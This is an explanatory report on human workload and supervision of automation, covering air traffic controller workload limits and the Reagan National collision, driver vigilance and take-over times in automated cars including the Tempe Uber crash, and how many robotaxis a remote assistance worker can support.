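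Those 42 minutes are 70% of the hour, and Eurocontrol classes any workload above that as overload. The other 30% is for recovery and for work that no single event triggers, such as generally monitoring the radar screen. Eurocontrol set the threshold by tuning the model against simulations with human participants. At least two working controllers from each simulated unit also check the routes, tasks and results.

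If each aircraft took 36 seconds, a 70% threshold would allow 70 aircraft an hour and a 90% threshold would allow 90. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the FAA includes scanning among the tasks it times, while Eurocontrol covers general monitoring with the unused 30%. Payne also attributed the FAA's higher threshold to its automation, which takes over flight-plan coordination and similar duties, leaving controllers more time to separate aircraft.

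Brazil uses a third method. It assumes that a controller with radar has 60% of the time available for planning how to separate aircraft, and divides that time by the radio time each aircraft needs. In the worked example, an aircraft stays 12 minutes and needs six calls of nine seconds each, or 54 seconds of radio time. Sixty per cent of 12 minutes is 432 seconds, so the limit is 432 divided by 54, or 8 aircraft. The old American formula gives 20 for the same 12 minutes, which the cap reduces to 18. The limits differ because the methods make different assumptions about which work counts, so each limit makes sense only within the method that produced it.

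### Measuring workload directly

Timing radio calls does not show how hard a controller is thinking, so researchers also measure what the controller experiences and how they react, usually in simulators.

| Method | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, a questionnaire after the task | The person's own view of mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and performance | Short peaks, which an overall rating smooths out |
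| A rating every few minutes during the task | How workload rises and falls | The busiest moments, when the person may ignore the prompt |
| A secondary task, such as responding to a light | Spare capacity left by the main task | Normal behaviour, because the extra task can interfere with it |
| Performance on the main task | Late handovers, missed calls and aircraft that come too close | Extra effort that keeps the results normal |
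| Heart rate, pupil size or brain activity | The body's response, continuously and without questions | The cause, which may be stress, movement or a change in the light |

These methods often disagree, sometimes even when none of them is faulty. A controller who works much harder to keep aircraft safely apart will report a higher workload while performance stays the same. Another may feel comfortable because they have missed a conflict. Payne advised starting with objective measures and refining the result with subjective ones.

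Researchers have not agreed on a *redline*, a workload above which performance collapses, partly because people adapt. A busy controller shortens calls, delays pilots' optional requests and stops tidying flight data. This protects the most important work for a while but uses up the slack, so the next surprise may cause an error at a workload that was manageable ten minutes earlier. Experience, fatigue and time on duty also affect how much a controller can handle. Researchers cannot settle the question by overloading controllers of real traffic until they fail.

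The queueing formula from the remote-operator example suggests that there may be no natural redline. If a controller's work consists of nine-second tasks that arrive at random, the average task waits about 10 seconds at 70% utilisation, 40 seconds at 90% and 85 seconds at 95%, with no sudden jump at any point. The acceptable limit depends on how long an aircraft can safely wait, which may be at least a minute for four aircraft on parallel routes but less for two on a collision course.

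### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists the FAA's decisions first in its statement of the probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to act on evidence of the danger, and the air traffic system relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. The helicopter crew also failed to keep clear of the jet. The report lists the tower team's high workload later, among several additional causes.

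Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the NTSB's analysis of workload in the control tower. One controller was handling both the airport's aeroplanes and the helicopters passing through, work that the tower could divide between two people. In the 20 minutes before the collision, he had between 7 and 12 aircraft. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had about ten aircraft, half of them helicopters. He thought about asking for a second controller but didn't, because a helicopter left. He said two more helicopters would have made him ask.

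About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller was handling 12 aircraft (seven aeroplanes and five helicopters). This was more than at the earlier peak, but the extra aircraft were aeroplanes. In the last two minutes before the collision, he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions, or about one every four seconds.

The tower had enough staff to separate the two jobs. The supervisor, who was responsible for that decision, told investigators that separating them had been unnecessary because there was only one helicopter at a time. He had been supervising for over two hours, and the NTSB thought his alertness had probably declined. Limits on time without a break applied to controllers but not to supervisors. The tower's procedures also gave controllers no guidance on when to ask for relief. Some controllers preferred the combined job because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague,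 which is an advantage in light traffic.

When the automatic conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before impact, the controller spoke to the helicopter crew in less than two seconds. But he asked whether they could see the jet and then told them to pass behind it, when he should have given both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an action to take. The NTSB reasoned that asking the question took less mental effort. A brief transmission from the helicopter also blocked the words "pass behind that". Many operators would need longer than this controller to respond. In a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues, cited by the NTSB, expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events.

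The NTSB concluded that combining the jobs had reduced the controller's awareness and that the supervisor should have separated them. It said only that with two controllers the helicopter "might" have received an earlier and more useful warning. The crew had told the controller twice that they had the jet in sight, so a second controller might have believed them too.

Managers had also failed to limit the traffic reaching the tower. Reagan National had an agreement with the regional control centre that arriving aircraft would be four miles apart, but an FAA review after the accident found that they were closer about 40% of the time. Tower controllers then had to make gaps themselves, often by asking pilots to land on another runway, as this controller had asked the jet's crew to do. In 2023 the regional centre requested a lower arrival rate, but nobody passed the request to higher levels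 because it was "too political". The centre also had software for spacing arrivals by time, but had left it inactive for at least ten years.

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident and, in March 2025, removed the section of helicopter route where it happened. In January 2026 the NTSB made 33 further recommendations to the agency. Several address workload by calling for time limits for supervisors, a tool to help them assess risk during a shift, written reasons for combining jobs, and a reassessment of the airport's arrival rate.

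### What automation adds, and what happens when it stops

Automation can raise a sector's capacity by reducing the work per aircraft. In a sector where aircraft stay six minutes, the old formula gives a limit of ten. If software did a quarter of the controller's work, each aircraft would take 27 seconds of the controller's time instead of 36, and the limit would rise to 13. But if the software failed with 13 aircraft in the sector, the controller would have 468 seconds of work to do every 360 seconds, a utilisation of 130%. Managers who plan an hour ahead could not remove the extra aircraft in time, and the controller might also have lost track of details that the software had been handling.

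Payne's case for the 90% threshold assumes the automation works. To justify a higher limit, researchers should also switch the automation off without warning during a trial at the higher traffic level, and measure how long controllers take to regain control and whether they miss any conflicts. Lower workload with the software running doesn't show that controllers can handle a failure, which is harder. If they can't recover at 13 aircraft, the limit has to stay closer to ten, or the software needs a backup that doesn't depend on controllers.

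*Adaptive automation* is meant to avoid permanent dependence by helping only when the controller is busy. A computer estimates workload from the traffic, the controller's performance or physiological signals, and takes over some tasks when the estimate passes a chosen threshold. Controllers keep more practice this way, but the designer has to choose the threshold without an agreed redline. Help arrives late if the threshold is too high, and the software is nearly always on if it is too low. The controller also has to notice each change in which tasks the software is handling, and a failure is most likely to matter during the busy periods the software is meant for.

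Automation can also protect aircraft without increasing the controller's traffic. The jet near Reagan National had a collision-avoidance system, but at that low altitude it could only warn the pilots of nearby traffic, not tell them how to avoid it. In simulations of the accident, the NTSB found that a newer system, modified to give such instructions at lower altitudes, would have cut the risk of collision by more than 90%. The pilots would still have had to respond, but they would not have needed the controller to notice the danger first. That benefit would shrink if managers used the new system to justify sending the tower more aircraft.

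## Monitoring an automated car and taking back control

Unlike an overloaded air traffic controller, the driver of a car that steers and brakes by itself has too little to do for most of a journey, and may then have a few seconds to prevent a crash. Some systems require the driver to watch the road the whole time and step in, unprompted, when the automation makes a mistake. Others let the driver look away, and sound an alert when the driver has to take over. The first task requires sustained attention and the second a quick response, so a driver who copes well with one may still fail at the other.

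The engineering association SAE International sorts automated driving into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which is *driver assistance*, the car controls its speed and lane position, but the driver must keep monitoring the road. At Level 3, *conditional automation*, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may do something else but has to respond to a *take-over request*. A Level 4 system needs no driver within the area it was built for. Uber meant its test cars to reach Level 4, but while the software was unreliable, an employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road as closely as a Level 2 driver should.

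### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last six seconds before the impact.

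| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
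| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

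Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The company expected the operator to handle real emergencies during the delay, but the car didn't signal when it began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond, so the operator could only have noticed the danger in time by watching the road.

The delay probably mattered less than it seems, because Uber also limited how abruptly the software could brake. Within that limit, a car that began to brake 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the car's factory-fitted emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had switched that system off during automated driving, because the two companies'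 radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

### A single monitor

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking. The two-second figure counts from when the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a curve seldom look beyond their own lane. That figure seems slightly low. Investigators apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time to impact, but a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. The car was 243 feet away and needed about 70 feet to stop, so the operator would have had about 2.7 seconds. Most attentive drivers could probably have braked in that time, but some would have been late.

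This operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and for 34% of the time the car was moving she was looking down towards where she had put it. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car crashed one lap later. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

Earlier in the trip, the car alerted the same operator that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Nineteen minutes after that, she had to notice a failure without an alert from the car. She had already completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, so she had little reason to expect an emergency on any particular lap.

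Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one ready to take over and one recording events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that simplified the recording and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people. The second person was not a full-time lookout but could still spot a hazard, and their presence would have made it awkward for the driver to watch television. If two people each look away 34% of the time, independently, nobody is watching about 12% of the time. In practice, each may rely on the other, so a second person may help less than this.

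Uber had a camera pointing at each operator but seldom checked the recordings. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Uber therefore had evidence that the problem went beyond one careless employee. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and poor protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it rarely fails.

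### Mackworth's clock

The Tempe crash is weak evidence of how well people can monitor when they try, because the operator was deliberately looking at something else. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied people who were trying. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them, so Mackworth built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second and took 100 steps to go round. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals of 45 seconds to ten minutes, the pointer jumped two steps at once. Observers watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump.

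In Mackworth's 1948 results, the classic demonstration of the vigilance decrement, observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. Most of the decline had happened by the second half hour, and performance then stayed nearly level, so attention does not collapse at the half-hour limit that Bainbridge drew from Mackworth's work. Even fresh observers missed about one jump in six, which would be far too many for a safety case that relies on people to catch 99 failures in 100.

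Mackworth also prevented much of the decline by having observers alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or by telling them after each signal whether they had caught it. A car can offer its driver a rest only if it can drive safely unsupervised in the meantime. Feedback is also hard to give, because the car can't report a failure that its own software has missed.

Later research has found that performance can decline sooner. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of occupational studies that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding tasks. The effect size for time on task, measured as partial eta squared, was often above 0.70. Sharpe and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that time on task explains most of the variation in performance.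 Partial eta squared leaves out variation that the analysis attributes to other factors. The figure still indicates a large effect within those experiments, but it doesn't show that time on watch causes 70% of missed hazards at work.

### Why people miss more signals, and whether drivers do too

Researchers disagree about why attention declines during monitoring. *Resource* theory holds that monitoring is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity faster than it recovers. *Resource-control* theory holds that the capacity remains but people gradually lose control over it, so more of it goes to daydreaming. A third explanation is that arousal falls, which fits the finding that caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce the decline without eliminating it. Sharpe and colleagues suspect a biological ceiling that training cannot raise much. They note that even experienced meditators, who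 train their attention, eventually decline, but acknowledge that the evidence doesn't settle whether the limit is hard or soft.

Some of the decline may come from greater caution about reporting signals rather than from worse perception. Suppose an observer at first catches 84% of signals and raises a false alarm on 1% of the ordinary steps, and an hour later catches 72% and raises a false alarm on 0.3%. Signal detection theory separates the ability to perceive a signal from the willingness to report one. By its measure, this observer perceives signals as well as before but, having learned that they are rare, wants more evidence before pressing the key. If false alarms had stayed at 1%, the drop to 72% would have meant a real loss of sensitivity. The pedestrian is in equal danger either way, but feedback or different incentives could correct excessive caution, while a loss of sensitivity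 would require rest or a change in the task.

It's also uncertain how well the laboratory results apply to driving. Critics cited by Sharpe and colleagues argue that experienced workers compensate with knowledge of the situation, and that laboratory findings do not always carry over to real work. A pedestrian in the headlights is much easier to see than a pointer jumping slightly farther than usual, and a road offers more variety than a blank clock. But Mackworth's observers had 24 signals an hour to keep them alert, while a good Level 2 system may go weeks without a dangerous mistake. Phones can also distract drivers. Mackworth's percentages therefore can't serve as an estimate of how often drivers will miss a failure, but there is no good reason to assume the true figure is lower.

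Crash records confirm that drivers miss obvious hazards. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, after analysing 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigation did not establish how often drivers had intervened successfully, so these numbers don't give a failure rate.

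### How long a take-over takes

At Level 3, drivers don't have to watch the road continuously, but they must take back control in time when asked. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest summary of how quickly they respond, covering 129 experiments and 4,556 participants. It defines take-over time as the interval from a request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The experiments produced 520 average times, one for each group and condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

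The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds around this mean measures how much the averages differed between conditions. It leaves out the differences among drivers within each condition, so it is the wrong number for a designer to use as the spread among drivers.

By comparing conditions within the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated how various circumstances changed the average time.

| Change in circumstances | Average effect |
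|---|---|
| The driver has more time before the deadline | 1.35 seconds slower |
| The driver is holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| The driver is looking at a screen or text without holding it | 0.29 seconds slower |
| The driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| The driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| There is other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
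| The request uses sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |

The last three rows come from five studies or fewer. The driver's age had no consistent effect, even though older drivers are slower in simple reaction tests. Perhaps they are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

The first row means that drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. They check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking the wheel, so a slow response may be a sensible choice rather than a limit. Drivers also respond faster when they have less time. Many of the short times come from experiments with a deadline of only a few seconds, so using them to justify an equally short deadline is circular reasoning.

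Several features of the experiments make drivers look faster than they would be on the road. Participants often took over more than once, and their second attempt was one second faster than their first. Reported averages left out anyone who never responded. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, although this could also slow people down, because a simulated crash can't hurt them. Zhang and colleagues warn that manufacturers can't use their results to determine how much time is safe, since crashes depend on the slowest drivers.

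Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers took to resume control without time pressure. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either monitored the automated car or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. The median take-over time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were monitoring and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading, whose times also varied more. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) reports that the drivers were aged 20 to 52, the simulated speed was 70 mph, and take-over times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the car travels about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest.

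### A deadline that the average driver meets

When the University of Southampton, where Eriksson and Stanton worked, announced the results in *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), it urged designers to look at the whole range of times and not just the average. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose drivers who are watching the road take a median of 4.5 seconds to respond, and drivers who are reading take a median of 6 seconds and vary more. Both sets are lognormal, like the response times in the nuclear section, with σ at 0.4 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The table gives the number of late responses per 1,000 requests.

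| Deadline | Watching the road | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 135 | 379 |
| 10 seconds | 23 | 153 |
| 15 seconds | 1 | 33 |
| 20 seconds | Fewer than 1 | 8 |

Nearly four in ten readers would miss a seven-second deadline, but because their mean time is 6.8 seconds, a manufacturer could truthfully claim that the average reader meets it. To bring late responses below 1%, the manufacturer would have to allow a little over 19 seconds.

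Reading raises the median response time by only 1.5 seconds, but with a ten-second deadline it makes late responses almost seven times as common, because the spread grows along with the median. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, with a correlation of 0.82 between the average time in a condition and the standard deviation among its drivers. Anything that slows the typical driver is therefore likely to slow the slowest drivers by more.

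Drivers who know they have only seven seconds would probably hurry, so fewer may be late than the table shows. But some would respond badly in their haste. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with short deadlines or high workload braked or steered dangerously hard.

### Hands on the wheel and awareness of the road

Most of these studies measure time only until the driver's first action. A 2026 experiment, *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, counted the take-over as complete when the driver pressed a button. A driver can press a button or grip a steering wheel before knowing whether there is a lorry in the next lane.

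Drivers regain control of the car in stages. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) treats the period after the driver's first action as a separate phase, *stabilisation*, in which the driver still has to resolve the situation and return to normal driving. It mentions an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. A study of take-over time would record these drivers as having responded, perhaps quickly.

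In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed some 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably again. The earlier figure of roughly 27 seconds for drivers returning from a secondary task also measures recovery. The average of 2.72 seconds measures the first reaction, so it doesn't contradict these numbers. The shorter time may be the relevant one if the driver only has to brake for a stationary car straight ahead, but merging into fast traffic requires situation awareness, which takes longer.

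### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems, which came into force in January 2021. It initially limited these systems to 60 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between opposing traffic. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, as well as automatic lane changes. Under the regulation, a take-over request is a *transition demand*, and it works as follows:

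1. If the system knows that it will have to stop driving, for instance at a motorway exit, it must warn the driver early enough to be able to halt before that point without help. If something unexpected happens, it must warn the driver as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The warning must escalate after no more than four seconds.
3. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, in which it slows down with its hazard lights on and stops. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the start of the demand before doing this, but may start at once if there is a severe fault.
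4. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing.

If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself, so the driver does not have to respond within the ten seconds to avoid a crash. In the earlier example, the car would slow down for the 153 readers in 1,000 who had not responded by then. Because the manoeuvre is a safe fallback, the safety case depends much less on how quickly the driver responds.

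The driver still matters, because a car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a collision, and if many drivers respond late there will be many such stops. A driver who grabs the wheel in alarm may also do worse than the automation would have. To reduce this risk, the regulation lets a driver who grips the wheel during a takeover demand take control only if the system also confirms that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. This is sensible, but a driver can look at the road for a second without understanding what is on it.

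The rule becomes harder to meet at higher speeds. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in the ten seconds the driver has to take over, then another 35 metres while braking gently to a stop, about 200 metres in total. At 130 km/h the total is about 520 metres. The long-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 metres. A fast Level 3 car therefore needs data from a map or other vehicles to detect a closed lane in time, or it must be able to stop without giving the driver the full ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommended better sensors and communication between vehicles rather than more sophisticated warning sounds.

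Ten seconds may be too little warning for drivers doing some of the things they would like to do, such as sleeping. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a 2025 study of drivers who had been asleep, used a simulated car that raised the reclined seat, gave a 30-second warning and then stopped if the driver did not respond. Regulation 157 does not allow drivers to sleep. The system must detect at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate movement, that the driver has been available within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it must warn the driver, and after 15 seconds without a suitable response it must issue a transition demand. Up to about 55 seconds could therefore pass between the last sign that the driver is available and the moment the car begins to stop.

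### What a camera can tell about the driver

Driver monitoring may also help at Level 2, though it may not solve the problem. The simplest kind detects whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel, but not where they are looking. A system with a camera aimed at the face can track the head, eyes and eyelids, and sound an alarm when the driver looks away for too long. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor after several seconds of inattention. It also put a second person back in the car, reactivated Volvo's emergency braking and limited its tests to 25 mph.

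The European Union now requires something similar for ordinary drivers. Since July 2026, every new car sold there must have a distraction warning that triggers when the driver looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. Such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before the impact in Tempe. The operator would have had roughly 1.4 seconds to look up, recognise the pedestrian and start braking hard enough to stop, and many people would have failed. But she had looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the previous three minutes, and for 26.5 seconds one lap earlier. The alarm would probably have sounded several times before the crash, and a supervisor who received each alert could have ended the drive. Monitoring may therefore prevent more crashes by changing drivers' habits than by warning them just before a collision.

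A camera cannot as easily detect that a driver's mind has wandered. Mackworth's observers missed the pointer's jumps even though their task was to watch the clock. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues reported a more direct test, in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Near the end, the car headed for a stationary vehicle or a large rubbish bag and did nothing to avoid it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Many of these drivers saw it but expected the car to avoid it.

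A better camera would probably not prevent such failures, because the drivers had seen the obstacle and misjudged what the car would do. Software might infer a wandering mind from a fixed stare or changes in blinking, but these signs are indirect and vary from person to person. A driver who is alert but wrongly confident would show even fewer signs. The experiment gives good evidence that a driver can pass a gaze check and still fail to intervene. However, people on a test track may assume that the organisers won't let them crash, so the share who crashed, 28%, is not a reliable estimate of the rate on public roads.

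Real crashes support the same conclusion. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, uses a camera to check their gaze. In early 2024, cars with the system engaged hit stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Manufacturers also choose how strictly the camera monitors drivers. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 driver-assistance systems and judged 11 of them poor. In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version of its supervised driving software would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although they are still supposed to monitor the car.

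Level 3 avoids this conflict because drivers don't have to watch the road, but few cars offer it. Honda leased about 100 cars with a Level 3 traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021, and later raised its system's top speed in Germany from 60 to 95 km/h. In December 2025 China approved two Level 3 models for limited use, at up to 50 and 80 km/h. But Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper, reported in January 2026 that Mercedes would leave the system out of its revised S-Class because of low demand and high costs. General Motors plans to introduce "eyes-off" driving in 2028. Until such systems become common, most people who buy a car that can steer itself will still have to supervise it, and a camera will be able to check little more than where they are looking.

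## How many robotaxis one remote worker can support

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so when its software needs help deciding how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote worker who serves many vehicles. In early 2026 Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had about 70 of these workers on duty for a fleet of more than 3,000. Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars need help, how long each answer takes, and how many cars need help at the same moment.

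### Driving, answering and watching

In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes the vehicle over a radio link. One person can drive only one vehicle at a time, and delays in the link are dangerous because a car at 30 mph travels four metres in 300 milliseconds. In *remote assistance*, the car drives itself and a person answers questions from its software, such as whether it may go around a parked lorry. The workload is the number of questions multiplied by the time each takes. *Fleet monitoring* means watching many vehicles for trouble that their software has not reported, so a person's ability to sustain attention limits how many they can watch.

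In February and March 2026, seven companies described their remote operations in letters to US Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry. They were Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven rely mainly on assistance. Only Tesla lets its staff drive a vehicle remotely, as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

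According to Waymo's letter, its workers also do not watch cars for signs of trouble. This spares them a task that people do badly, but it leaves no protection against errors that the software fails to detect. For example, Uber's software in Tempe never identified that the pedestrian was crossing the road, so nothing would have triggered a request for help.

### Fan-out

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can supervise before their performance falls below an acceptable level. It needs two measurements. *Neglect time* is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person must then spend on it before leaving it alone again. While one machine runs unattended, the person has time to serve others, so

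fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

where the 1 is the machine that is running unattended. If each vehicle runs for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can support 11 vehicles. They help ten of them while the first is running, then return to the first.

This schedule leaves the person no spare time, and it works only if the vehicles' requests for help never overlap. If both times instead vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times gives an average wait of just over two minutes with 11 vehicles and about 40 seconds with six.

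Missy Cummings and P. J. Mitchell, who studied the control of drones, added waiting to the formula in 2008:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs time to work out what this one is doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each vehicle waits one minute per cycle, the fan-out falls from 11 to 10/2 + 1, or 6.

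The correction counts each minute a vehicle waits as a minute of the operator's work. This is accurate when the operator spends that minute working out the vehicle's situation. But when the vehicle is in a queue, the operator is working on something else, and the correction is better understood as a penalty for delay. Waiting also increases with the number of vehicles, so an analyst can't safely use waiting times measured with three vehicles to predict performance with ten.

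### What the experiments found

In 2004, Olsen and Stephen Wood tested the equation by giving people groups of simulated robots and measuring how many they kept active. They reported that the equation held. But they also used it to calculate interaction effort, which is hard to observe directly, so their method is better suited to comparing two control screens than to setting a safe number of robots.

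Cummings and Mitchell applied their version to a simulation of identical drones that worked independently. Including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost situation awareness. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. These percentages compare one prediction with another, so they indicate how much waiting can matter, but not whether the lower prediction is accurate.

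In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines significantly once utilisation passes 70%, which is also Eurocontrol's threshold for air traffic controllers. The limit of 12 to 16 is specific to that missile task, and one worker could support many more robotaxis if each asked for help once an hour. The utilisation threshold is more likely to apply to robotaxis, although remote workers who answer isolated questions don't have to keep a whole fleet in mind.

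### Why a fleet is a queue

Waymo's remote workers share one queue of requests from the whole fleet. After answering one car, a worker takes the next request, which may come from a different city. A fixed number of vehicles per worker is therefore a poor description of how robotaxi companies operate.

In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, each car sends one question an hour to a remote worker. Each question takes a minute to answer, and the car stops until it gets the answer. Fifty questions arrive every minute, so 70 workers are busy 71% of the time. If the questions arrive independently and at random, the standard formula for call centres implies that only about one in 200 has to wait for a free worker. If the company assigned each worker their own 43 cars, the workers would be just as busy, but the average question would wait 75 seconds. Waits are much shorter with a shared pool because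 while some cars are sending more questions than usual, others are sending fewer.

The company also appears to have plenty of spare capacity. By Olsen and Goodrich's formula, one worker could support 60 of these cars, since each runs for 59 minutes between questions that take a minute to answer.

Now suppose every car sends questions twice as often. A hundred questions arrive each minute and the workers answer 70, so the backlog at first grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, more than 200 cars are waiting, and a new question waits more than three minutes for a worker. The growth slows because waiting cars send no new questions, but the backlog levels off only when about 900 cars, or 30% of the fleet, are stopped. Each question then holds up a car for almost 13 minutes. If stopped cars also block other robotaxis, which then need help too, the total will be higher.

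*Correlated demand* of this kind, where one cause makes many vehicles need help at once, removes the advantage of the shared pool. In this example, a 40% rise in demand uses up the spare capacity. Average utilisation does not show this risk, and neither does the call-centre formula, because it treats requests as independent.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need help, how many remote workers they have, where those workers are and how long communication takes. All seven refused to say how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which also gives figures from follow-up correspondence. The delays in the table are one-way transmission times, so they exclude the time a request waits for a worker and the time the worker takes to answer.

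| Company | Remote workers | Location | Transmission delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 on duty at any time | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Not given | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | Several US centres | Up to 333 ms |
| May Mobility | "A relatively small number" | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Usually 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
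| Motional | Not given | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Not given | United States | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Not given | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |

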